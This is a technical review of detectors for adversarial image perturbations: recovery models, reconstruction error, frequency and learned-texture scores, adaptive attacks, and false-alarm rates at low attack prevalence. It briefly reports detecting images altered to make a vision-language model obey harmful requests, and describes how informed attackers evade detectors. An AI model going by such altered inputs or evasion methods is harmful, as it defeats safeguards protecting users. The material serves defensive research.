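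Clean images may explain some of the advantage. Denoised smoothing tends to remove too much, which could change the labels and maps of clean images and cause false alarms. The only relevant published figures come from the equal mix of adversarial, clean and noisy images described earlier. After recovery, the classifier's accuracy on the mix was 88.26% with denoised smoothing and 89.11% with CDD-RED. If the whole difference came from the clean third, accuracy on clean images was about 2.6 points higher with CDD-RED. If each of denoised smoothing's extra errors was also a changed label, CDD-RED's false positive rate on the label-change test would be 2.6 points lower, and its area under the ROC curve would be only about 0.013 larger. The real difference on clean images could be greater if CDD-RED did worse than denoised smoothing on the other two groups combined.

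Attribution maps could reveal an attack when recovery weakens the perturbation but leaves the attacker's label in place. They could also prevent a false alarm when recovery changes a clean image's label from one breed of dog to another, since the maps would highlight the same dog before and after recovery. But a detector that tolerated such label changes would also miss an attack that swapped two breeds.

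The following invented figures for 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean images show how these effects might combine.

| | Adversarial | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes, maps differ | 774 | 30 |
| Label changes, maps alike | 86 | 20 |
| Label stays, maps differ | 28 | 19 |
| Label stays, maps alike | 112 | 931 |

The label-change test flags 860 adversarial images and 50 clean ones. The map detector flags 802 and 49, so in this case it catches fewer attacks with nearly the same number of false alarms. If the maps differed for 100 of the 140 adversarial images that kept their label, the map detector would flag 874 and be slightly better. Which detector is better depends on how often the maps reveal an attack that recovery failed to undo, and Gong and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this.

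### A measurement that would settle it

A researcher could find out whether the attribution maps are worth computing by using the images and recovery models that Gong and colleagues already had. For each recovery model, they would count how many adversarial and clean images change label after recovery. These counts would give the label-change test's true and false positive rates, including changes to a third label, whose share is unknown. They could then compare the test's true positive rate with the map detector's at the same false positive rate.

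To find the source of any gain, the researcher could split the images by whether recovery changed their label and compute the map score's AUC within each group. If the AUC is near 0.5 in both groups, the maps add nothing beyond the label change. If it is well above 0.5 among the images that kept their label, the maps can reveal attacks that still fool the classifier after recovery.

The plain denoiser would be especially useful in this test because as many as 57% of the adversarial images may have kept the attacker's label after it ran. If the map detector caught many of those images without flagging many clean ones, the maps would clearly be providing information of their own.

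The researcher could also remove the effect of the label by computing both maps for f(z), the label of the original input. Any difference between the maps would then come from what the recovery model did to the image. In ResNet50, where the weights for a given label are fixed, this difference would come entirely from the filters' responses.

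## What else in an estimated perturbation can serve as a detection score?

Gong and colleagues' detector compares attribution maps, so it uses the recovered image but not the perturbation estimate z − D(z) itself. Other detectors score the estimate directly. Some measure its size or frequency content, and others train a second network to classify whether it comes from an adversarial or a clean image.

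### Size

The simplest score is the reconstruction error, which is the size of whatever the recovery model changed:

E(z) = ‖z − D(z)‖ₚ.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) computes it with an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output through a simpler internal representation. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder only on clean images, so it should copy them better than it copies adversarial images.

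A score based on the ℓp norm is sensitive to the largest change in any one pixel when p is high, and gives more weight to many small changes when p is low. Meng and Chen suggested running one detector with the ℓ1 norm and one with the ℓ2 norm, and flagging an image if either score exceeds its threshold. They set each threshold as low as they could while keeping the false positive rate on a set of clean images below a chosen limit. This procedure needs no adversarial images, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attack to prepare for.

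Reconstruction error is an imperfect detection score because it includes everything the autoencoder fails to copy. In Meng and Chen's pictures, the difference between a reconstructed adversarial image and the clean original shows the outlines of the original object, although the attack's perturbation has no such pattern. When the perturbation is small, these outlines can hide it, making the detector less effective.

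Meng and Chen therefore added a detector that compares the classifier's probabilities for z and D(z) using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This change in probabilities can be too small to detect when the classifier is very confident. For example, if its raw scores for two labels are 30 and 10 before reconstruction and 20 and 10 after it, the first label has a probability above 99.99% both times, so the divergence is almost zero. Dividing the raw scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities gives 88% and 73%, which are easy to tell apart. This score is finer than the label-change test because it can reveal a loss of confidence even when the label stays the same.

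MagNet discards the images it flags, so its autoencoder only has to correct small perturbations in the images that reach the classifier. On MNIST digits, MagNet flagged or correctly classified more than 99% of adversarial images for nine of ten attacks. These attackers knew the classifier but not MagNet's weights. An attacker who knew the autoencoder's weights fooled MagNet every time. Choosing at random among several autoencoders raised accuracy to 80% against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use.

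*MagNet* had reported success against attacks that minimise the ℓ2 norm, but *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found it less effective against attacks that favour a small ℓ1 norm, even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) also notes this weakness.

Recent detectors still use the size of the estimated perturbation as a score, but with stronger denoisers. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies a model that generates future video frames before choosing an action. Its detector adds a little noise to these frames, computes a correction with a denoiser, and uses the size of the correction as the score. The AUC was 1.00 at two larger attack budgets and 0.89 at the smallest, where the true positive rate was only 62% at a false positive rate of 5%. Simple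 measures of the size of the data itself, such as the largest value, had an AUC of about 0.5.

Ordinary noise can also produce large residuals. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies a classifier split between two machines, where a noisy connection can corrupt the data passed between them. The noise raises the reconstruction error of clean inputs, so a detector based on that error flags many of them as adversarial. The paper's method adds a score based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the residual's entries from their median. For example, a spike of noise that changes the residuals from (1, 1, 2, 2, 3) to (1, 1, 2, 2, 30) raises their total from 9 to 36 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1.

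### Frequency content

Two estimates of the same size can have different patterns. In the four-pixel example, the perturbation estimate was (+2, −2, +2, −2). Suppose the recovery model removes (+2, +2, +2, +2), a slight change in brightness, from a clean image. Both estimates have an ℓ2 length of 4, so size can't separate them.

The discrete cosine transform of an estimated perturbation can also serve as a detection score. It rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of cosine waves, from coarse to fine, and gives the strength of each. All the energy is in the coarsest wave, which is constant, for the clean image, while the adversarial image has none there and 85% in the finest wave.

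Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) built a detector on this idea in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They had found that compression based on the cosine transform could weaken universal perturbations, but it was hard to choose how much to compress without knowing whether an image was perturbed. They therefore used the transform for detection and left recovery to a separate model, the perturbation rectifying network (PRN).

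The PRN changes the image before the classifier receives it. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and the PRN learns to produce images that the classifier labels the same way as their clean versions. Training doesn't penalize pixel error, so what the PRN removes may differ a lot from δ. About half of the training images were clean, which helps keep the PRN from damaging images that need no correction.

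The detector works as follows:

1. Run the input z through the PRN and subtract the output from z.
2. Convert the difference to greyscale and apply the cosine transform.
3. Take the logarithm of each coefficient's absolute value, so that weak waves count as well as strong ones.
4. Give the results to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups.

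If the support vector machine flags z, the classifier labels the PRN's output. Otherwise it labels z itself.

For each classifier, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 universal perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and 25 with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. They kept five of each kind for testing. Since computing more would have been slow, they expanded each training set to 250 by taking random walks along the directions of the existing perturbations.

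The table shows results for the GoogLeNet classifier when half of the test images were perturbed. The last two columns give its accuracy as a share of its accuracy on clean images.

| Test perturbation | Training perturbation | Detector accuracy | Recovering every image | Recovering flagged images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 94.6% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 98.5% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
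| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 92.4% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 81.3% | 93.8% | 94.3% |

The detector performed worst when trained on ℓ2 perturbations and tested on ℓ∞ ones. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ perturbations for GoogLeNet had an average ℓ2 norm of about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the two other classifiers they tested. The size of a perturbation therefore affects detection even when the detector uses frequencies.

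Gating scored slightly higher in every row, including the last, where the detector was wrong about nearly a fifth of the images. Most of those errors must have been false alarms. On the table's scale, recovery gained about 65 points on perturbed images and lost about 2 points at most on clean ones, so missing a perturbed image did far more harm than recovering a clean one. If the missed images would have gained as much as the others, the detector missed fewer than 1% of the perturbed images and flagged about 37% of the clean ones. That many false alarms would make it a poor detector for an operator who discards flagged images, but they do little harm when flagged images are only sent to recovery.

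Akhtar and colleagues report that unnecessary recovery lowers accuracy by 1–2%. This seems to be a net figure, because on ordinary images recovery presumably also corrects some labels that were wrong to begin with. In a second test, which used only images that GoogLeNet had labelled correctly when clean, gating raised accuracy on the ℓ2 mix from 92.4% to 94.8%. Only half of the images were clean, so ungated recovery must have changed the correct labels of at least about 5% of the clean ones. A label-change test based on this PRN would therefore have a false positive rate of at least about 5% on correctly labelled images.

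### Learned texture

A second network can also learn which features of the perturbation to use. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (Dong et al., 2022) trains one network to extract the perturbation and another to classify it.

The extractor G is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It outputs the perturbation estimate directly, so the recovered image is z − G(z). For one training image, its loss is

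MSE(G(z), z − x) + CE(f(z − G(z)), f(x)).

The first term is the mean squared error between the estimated and true perturbations. The true perturbation of a clean image is zero, so the extractor learns to estimate zero perturbation for clean images. The second term is a cross-entropy that is high if the classifier f labels the recovered image differently from the clean image. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

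The two terms have equal weight, but the second probably has more influence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, completely missing a perturbation of 8/255 adds only 0.001 to the first term, while a wrong label can easily add 2 to the second.

The second network, C, outputs the probability that an estimate came from an adversarial image. Its loss is

−[t ln C(G(z)) + (1 − t) ln(1 − C(G(z)))],

where t is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. (The formula in the paper has the recovered image as the input to C, but the text and the diagram both describe the extracted perturbation.)

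On CIFAR-10, when training and testing used the same kind of attack, the detector was right at least 93% of the time for PGD, almost always for C&W, and about 89–90% of the time for DeepFool. It often failed on other kinds of attack, but its accuracy hardly depended on which of three classifiers the attacker had targeted. Two of the three DeepFool rows are identical to the last digit, even though they are supposed to come from different training classifiers, so one may be a copying error.

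Dong and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations and compared four detectors on ImageNet. Their own detector was at least 99.95% accurate, and PACA, which uses the image and the classifier's gradient, did just as well. MagNet was only about 58% accurate. If half of the test images were clean, as in their other tests, MagNet's accuracy and F1 score imply that it flagged about 39% of the adversarial images and 23% of the clean ones. MagNet was the only one of the four trained without adversarial images, so the comparison shows how much the others gained from training on the attacks.

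Recovery was much less complete than detection. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on clean, adversarial and recovered images.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Adversarial | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 67.27% | 19.35% | 67.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 65.78% | 18.17% | 57.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 79.47% | 19.42% | 63.68% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 66.73% | 5.69% | 53.78% |
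| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 62.47% | 5.80% | 52.62% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 60.13% | 24.47% | 51.29% |

Recovery restored between 74% and 83% of the accuracy lost to the attacks, except for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. The second network can recognise an attack's texture in an estimate too inaccurate to restore the label.

Dong and colleagues call their method "model-free", which is true once the detector is in use, because it never queries the classifier. But training the extractor this way requires access to a suitable classifier, because the cross-entropy term depends on the classifier's outputs.

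They also extended the second network to classify the attack as PGD, C&W or DeepFool. The attack recogniser that Souri and colleagues had trained a year earlier can also serve as a detector, because clean images were one of its classes. However, they presented that work as a study of attacks, not as a defence.

The estimate made the biggest difference on clean images. From the image alone, the network recognised only 12.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images, worse than random guessing among six classes. With the estimate, it recognised all of them. On Tiny ImageNet, the estimate raised the figure from 62.5% to 99.7%. As a detector, the network with the estimate therefore had a false positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Its true positive rate is at least the share of attacks it classified correctly, which was 57.7% for the hardest attack on Tiny ImageNet. It may be much higher,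 because an attack mistaken for another still counts as detected.

Here too, the network could recognise adversarial images without recovering them well. It recognised nearly all PGD images on Tiny ImageNet, but recovery raised ResNet50's accuracy on them only from 0.3% to 37.8%, compared with 65.1% on clean images. Recovery changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.1 percentage points for every classifier.

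### Searching in the part of the image that the classifier uses

The methods so far try to make z − D(z) as close to the perturbation as possible, or at least to leave little else in it. In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) deliberately left some of the image in the residual. They reasoned that an attack mostly changes the features the classifier relies on, so detection should focus on those features.

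They trained two networks together on clean images. An autoencoder produces a reconstruction G(x), and a classifier has to label x − G(x), the part that the autoencoder left out. The training minimises

reconstruction loss + γ × classification loss,

where γ sets the balance between the two goals. The reconstruction loss includes a penalty that keeps the autoencoder's internal code simple, so the autoencoder can't copy everything. It tends to keep backgrounds, lighting and other content that many classes share. The residual x − G(x) has the details that identify the class, such as a dog's ears and nose.

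Most of the PGD perturbation ended up in the residual left after subtracting the reconstruction from the image. On a subset of ImageNet, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was 9% of the image's, while the change it caused in the residual had a norm 32% of the residual's. Subtracting the reconstruction therefore made the attack more than three times as large relative to the signal containing it, without any training on attacks.

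Yang, Zhou and colleagues then applied each of three existing detectors to the whole image and to the residual. All three use the activations in a classifier's inner layers. Kernel density measures how close an image's activations are to those of clean training images. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations are from a typical pattern, allowing for how much they normally vary. The table shows some of the true negative rates (one minus the false positive rate) at a true positive rate of 95%.

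| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10, image | CIFAR-10, residual | ImageNet, image | ImageNet, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, FGSM | 42.4% | 57.1% | 8.8% | 99.4% |
| Kernel density, PGD (ℓ∞) | 73.1% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Local dimensionality, C&W | 75.0% | 76.4% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Mahalanobis, PGD (ℓ2) | 76.7% | 99.1% | 44.2% | 95.4% |

The residual gave better results than the whole image in all 30 combinations of detector, attack and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. But the two setups also used different classifiers. The residual tests used a classifier trained on residuals, which the attacks targeted, while the whole-image tests used an ordinary classifier. Part of the improvement may come from the different classifier or from attacks that were easier to detect.

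The same split can also help recover the label, because the reconstruction G(z) is mostly free of the perturbation. A classifier trained on reconstructions labelled 77.1% of PGD images correctly on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier got none right. The attacker in this test knew the ordinary classifier but not the autoencoder. But accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 86.8%, because the reconstruction lacks the details that best identify the class. The balance γ also affects detection and label recovery differently, so an operator who wants both might need two versions of the model.

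### Detectors that don't estimate the perturbation

Some recent detectors reach similar accuracy without a recovery model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from the input image. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then labels the image as adversarial or normal. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%, depending on the attack and the type of classifier.

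They also offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean and adversarial images in the space of these statistics, but it only constructs a boundary between one clean image and its own adversarial version, which is possible for any two different points. It doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, reduces the input to one number:

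T(z) = gradient energy of z / sum of squared pixel values of z.

Gradient energy is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. In a clean photograph, most of it is at the edges of objects, while FGSM adds it nearly everywhere. Corbino computed the gradients with mimetic operators, which are as accurate at the border of the image as inside it. The method needs no training, and its threshold comes from clean images.

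On a standard photograph of peppers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth perturbation with the same maximum size changed T by only about 1%. These results come from a single photograph, so they don't measure how much T varies between clean photographs. Differences in texture could hide an attack here, as they did in the Gaussian example.

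*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) uses two copies of a classifier. One takes the original image, and the other, which has had extra training on compressed images, takes a JPEG2000-compressed version. For each copy, the method measures how far the input's inner-layer features are from those typical of each class, using several noisy versions of the input for stability. The detection score is the distance between the two sets of measurements. Compression weakens the perturbation, so the score should be higher for an adversarial image than for a clean one.

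The method flagged between 97.0% and 100% of adversarial images across seven attacks and three datasets. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, high enough for all the clean images to pass. They appear to have set these thresholds using the test images, which would guarantee that there were no false alarms. The method flagged every FGSM image from CIFAR-10, even though the uncompressed classifier still labelled 63% of them correctly. A label-change test would probably have missed many of those correctly labelled images, since recovery had no wrong label to correct.

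*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses random noise instead of compression to detect attacks on classifiers that label medical scans "healthy" or "diseased". The detector adds Gaussian noise to a scan eight times, takes the median change in the classifier's output, and flags the scan if that change is more than twice the standard deviation found for clean scans. The noise is stronger than the perturbation but has no particular direction, so it tends to disrupt the attack without affecting a confident diagnosis.

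The detector had a true positive rate of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 3.0%, averaged over three classifiers, three kinds of scan and four attacks. These figures exclude failed attacks and scans the classifier had already misclassified. When the researchers included such cases for one chest X-ray classifier, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked scans. The attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which leaves a scan close to the boundary between the two labels, where noise can easily restore the original label.

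A detector can also use the classifier's internal representations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) scores how much an image's representation changes from layer to layer, on the hypothesis that an attack often causes unusually large changes in a few consecutive layers.

### What an explicit estimate adds

A perturbation estimate is computed from z, so it can't contain information about the attack that z lacks. In principle, a good enough detector could work just as well on z alone. The estimate is still useful in practice because subtracting a reconstruction removes much of the ordinary image, which a detector would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

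The best evidence that an estimated perturbation helps detection comes from studies that tested detectors with and without it. Souri and colleagues' network could hardly recognise clean CIFAR-10 images without the estimate, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues improved three detectors by applying them to a residual. But FeatureLens can also detect attacks, at least familiar ones, from well-chosen statistics of the whole image. Nobody has compared it with the detectors of Dong and colleagues or Akhtar and colleagues on the same images and attack budgets, so there is no good basis for saying that detectors that use an estimate are more accurate.

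Correcting the label doesn't always require an estimate of the perturbation either. When there are only two possible diagnoses and an attack has reversed the right one, flagging the image is enough to show that the other diagnosis is correct. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's compressed classifier correctly labelled 81.6% of the FGSM images from CIFAR-10, compared with 62.7% for the uncompressed one. An explicit recovery model is more useful when there are many labels and compression or noise leaves too much of the perturbation in place.

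The clearest advantage of estimating the perturbation is that it can reveal more about the attack. Corbino's score, for example, was about twice as high after FGSM as after PGD, but an investigator with a single suspect image doesn't know what the clean version would have scored. A high score could come from FGSM on a smooth photograph, PGD on a rougher one, or a clean picture of gravel. An estimate of the perturbation at least partly separates the attack from the photograph, and gives the investigator a pattern to compare with those of known attacks.

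## Does recovery-based detection hold up against new attacks, informed attackers and ordinary traffic?

Most of the detection results so far come from favourable tests. Researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same kinds of attack, the attackers didn't know about the detector, and about half of the images were adversarial. An operator can't rely on any of these conditions, and detectors often do much worse when even one of them changes.

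### Attacks missing from the training data

Dong and colleagues trained their detector, which classifies the perturbation estimate, on one kind of attack at a time and tested it on three. Half of the images in each test were clean. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training and test attacks both targeted ResNet50.

| Training attack | Tested on PGD | Tested on C&W | Tested on DeepFool |
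|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.88% | 99.28% | 53.53% |
| C&W | 50.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% |
| DeepFool | 50.03% | 50.28% | 89.85% |

The detector trained on PGD also caught C&W images but was near chance on DeepFool. Training on C&W or DeepFool didn't help with any other attack.

A detector that gives every image the same answer gets 50% on an equal mix. If it calls every image clean, it is right about the clean half, and if it calls every image adversarial, it is right about the other half. More generally, accuracy on an equal mix is

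(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2,

so 50% means that the detector flags adversarial images exactly as often as clean ones.

The detector trained on C&W almost certainly labelled every image clean in the PGD and DeepFool tests. It made no errors on the mix of C&W and clean images, so it flagged none of the clean ones. If the other tests used similar clean images, its 50% accuracy there came from labelling those correctly and missing every adversarial image. By the same reasoning, the detector trained on PGD caught only about 7% of DeepFool images. Dong and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on C&W mistakes PGD images for clean ones because PGD perturbations are simpler than C&W ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

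They then trained the detector on all three attacks and report high accuracy on three others: AutoAttack, a version of FGSM that takes repeated steps with momentum, and an attack that changes a single pixel. The first two rely heavily on gradients, as PGD does, so they are fairly similar to the attacks used in training. The single-pixel attack is a harder test of whether the detector can generalise.

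*FeatureLens*, the detector that uses 51 statistics of the whole image, transferred better. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on others, its accuracy ranged from about 86% to 99.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, because the images and attacks differ.

The lowest accuracy, 86.17%, came from training a small neural network on C&W and testing it on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The AUC was 0.992, so the scores separated adversarial and clean images almost perfectly, and most of the errors came from using a threshold suited to C&W on DAmageNet. An operator facing an unknown attack can't adjust the threshold to fit it, so the AUC overstates how well the detector would work in use.

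Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% when the alterations were limited to 16/255 to 98.2% when they were unlimited. Even the smallest limit is twice the 8/255 that researchers often use.

### Does good recovery carry over to detection?

Gong and colleagues tested CDD-RED's recovery, but not detection, on several attacks it hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often the recovered image got the clean label and how often the perturbation estimate reproduced the attacker's label.

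| Attack | Clean label, plain denoiser | Clean label, CDD-RED | Attacker's label, CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training | 42.80% | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| AutoAttack | 84.69% | 94.58% | 88.39% |
| Feature attack | 82.90% | 93.25% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein attack | 92.50% | 97.50% | 37.50% |
| PGD on CIFAR-10 | 9.90% | 71.80% | 99.55% |
| PGD on smoothed classifiers | 68.13% | 76.10% | 61.54% |

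A feature attack makes the classifier's inner-layer activations resemble those for a different picture. A Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the image, rather than how much each pixel changes. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of its input. The recovery models in the CIFAR-10 row were trained only on ImageNet pictures.

CDD-RED restored the clean label more often for the first three new attacks than for the familiar ones. But the plain denoiser's success rate rose even more, which suggests that the new perturbations were easier to disrupt. CDD-RED's estimates of the perturbations were sometimes poor, and for the Wasserstein attack they reproduced the wrong label only 37.5% of the time. An estimate that is too small can restore the label and still be too weak to fool the classifier, as in the four-pixel example.

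The Wasserstein figures are also in some doubt. Gong and colleagues write that alignment with clean labels was lower for this attack, but their table shows it higher and the adversarial alignment lower. They may have meant that the adversarial alignment was lower. If the two rows in the table were swapped instead, CDD-RED restored the clean label only 37.5% of the time.

Good recovery here doesn't show that detection would also be good. If all the attacks succeeded, the label-change test with CDD-RED would catch at least 94% of AutoAttack images. But these figures include no clean inputs, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from them. Gong and colleagues also ran their attribution-map detector only on familiar attacks. A label-change test has no second network that could overfit to one attack's texture, so it might transfer better than Dong and colleagues' detector, but neither study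 tested this.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Gong and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the recovery model, had an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255, and aimed to fool the classifier even after recovery. CDD-RED restored the clean label for only 36.29% of the images, compared with 33.20% for the plain denoiser and 27.27% for denoised smoothing.

This undermines any detector that depends on recovery to undo the attack. The minimum true positive rate of the label-change test drops from about 86% to 36%, assuming every image fooled the classifier before recovery. Third labels could again make the actual rate higher, but this attacker was only trying to defeat recovery. An attacker who also targeted the detector could probably get more images past it.

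Many detectors have failed against informed attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017, and MagNet failed completely when the attacker knew its weights. Yun and colleagues list results for five later detectors against an attack that takes the detector into account. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, four of the five stopped none of the attacks, and the fifth, BEYOND, stopped 13.8%. One of those four was DLA, which Dong and colleagues compared with their own detector.

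Yun and colleagues ran their own detector through the same test and a harder one. The detector applies the idea of recovery to the classifier's activations. Small networks trained on clean images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. A second score measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image changes slightly.

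Against ordinary PGD at 8/255, this detector caught 99.27% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. Against the attack used on the other five detectors, the classifier gave the right label or the detector raised a flag on 33.7% of images. In the harder test, this fell to 21–23%. Accepting a false positive rate of 50% would raise it to 69–75%, but that is too many false alarms for practical use.

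The attacker had to compromise between fooling the classifier and lowering the reconstruction score. The best changes for these two goals conflicted on 99.8% of the successful PGD images that Yun and colleagues examined. At a smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255, the system withstood the attack on 75.4% of images in the first of the two tests.

The detector was more useful alongside a classifier trained to resist attacks. In the harder test, the combination withstood attacks on more than 93% of images. In a separate comparison, a robust classifier resisted 55.9% of adaptive attacks, and adding the detector raised this to 83.1%.

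*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* found a similar conflict with its denoiser-based detector for generated video frames. An informed attacker could push the detector's AUC below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate altered frames as cleaner than unaltered ones. But this reduced the corruption in the frames by 77%, from 0.279 to 0.064. The paper concludes that the defence holds, but in practice that depends on how much harm the remaining corruption can cause and whether an attacker can find a better balance between damage and concealment.

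Kayhan and Yan's speech system is less encouraging, since it missed most altered recordings once the attacker knew about the gate. So informed attackers don't completely defeat every recovery-based detector, but detection rates for uninformed attacks are a poor guide to how well a detector will catch informed ones.

### One attack in a thousand

Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Of the 5,090 flagged images, 95 are adversarial, or about 2%.

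In general, the share of flags that are real is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p is the share of adversarial inputs. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 9% of the flags would be real. With 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones, so about 49% would be real.

Catching more attacks would hardly make the detector's flags more reliable. Even if it caught every adversarial image, only 2% of the images it flagged would be adversarial at a false positive rate of 5%. When attacks are rare, that share depends mostly on the false positive rate, which tests on equal mixes of clean and adversarial images tend to neglect.

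The right threshold also depends on how common attacks are. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues' detector caught 86.8% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but only 57.7% at 1%. They also calculated overall accuracy, counting a flagged clean image as an error and a flagged adversarial image as a success. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, accuracy was 91.75% at the 1% false positive rate and 88.53% at the 5% rate. Based on their figures, the 5% rate gives higher accuracy only when more than about 14% of inputs are adversarial.

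False alarms do less harm with gating, but an operator who has a person review each flagged image, or who wants to investigate the attacker, would spend nearly all of that effort on clean images.

### Noise, compression and unfamiliar pictures

Clean images in ordinary traffic are often noisy, blurred or compressed. A recovery model may remove some of this damage as well as adversarial perturbations, so a damaged clean image can look like an attacked one.

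Yun and colleagues set a threshold that gave a false positive rate of about 5% on undamaged images, then applied it to damaged ones. Changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, and blurring raised the rate only to 6.5%. But the detector flagged 35% of images with strong Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones.

Setting a new threshold for each kind of damage brought the rates back to about 5%. This requires clean images with the same damage, and the operator has to know which kind to expect. It can also lower the detection rate. In a related analysis, Yun and colleagues detected 79.8% of attacks when they calibrated a similar score on noisy images, compared with 96.1% when they used cropped images.

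A detector that has learned the texture of particular attacks may handle noise better. Dong and colleagues turned some pixels in clean images black or white, and their detector lost only a little accuracy. But this noise looks quite different from a PGD perturbation, and the test didn't include compression.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also reports that its detector distinguishes Gaussian noise from attacks with 96.43% accuracy, an AUC of 0.99, precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.96. If half of the test images were adversarial, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, with one attack in 1,000 inputs, only about 3% of flagged inputs would be adversarial, so even this result is far from good enough for an operator who rarely faces attacks.

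JPEG compression can make a detector flag pictures that haven't been attacked. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) studied attacks on classifiers that label pictures of faces as real or fake. Its first detector was based on how the outputs of eight such classifiers changed when a picture was cropped. The detector had an AUC of 0.98 on a small test. On the full competition data, however, it flagged 87.2% of the real pictures with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, compared with 6.7% of those at 90 or above, because compression produced nearly the same pattern of outputs as an attack.

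Kim and colleagues then tried a simple form of recovery, a three-by-three median filter, and scored each image by how much the filter changed the classifier's raw output. With the best of six classifiers, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the source of the images. When they first compressed the images at quality 80, the AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. So compression can make clean images look attacked and can hide the signs of a real attack.

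Detection performance also depended on the classifier. On the researchers' own competition images, the AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.98 across the six classifiers, although all six started from the same pretrained network and were tested with the same filter.

### Detectors designed for few false alarms

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) presents a detector with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Three small networks score the activations in CLIP's layers. If their average score passes a threshold, a separate support vector machine has to confirm the alarm.

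The second check addresses a weakness of any single score. If a clean image scores higher than an adversarial one, a threshold high enough to let the clean image pass will also miss the adversarial one. A second check can let the clean image pass and still catch the adversarial one. Over ten versions of the detector, adding this check removed 62% of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

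Wan and Yang used 50,000 clean images to set a threshold that fewer than 0.1% of clean images should exceed. A threshold exceeded by 50 of the sample images, or 0.1%, would be too low about half the time, because the sample might contain unusually few high-scoring images. They therefore chose a stricter threshold that has at least a 95% chance of keeping the true rate below 0.1%. By their formula, only about 38 of the 50,000 images exceed it.

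The table shows some of their results against PGD on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. All the detectors had the same target and calibration images.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms per 100,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 27 |
| TTP | 95.56% | 89 |
| CSR | 76.55% | 99 |
| Feature Squeezing | 21.46% | 79 |

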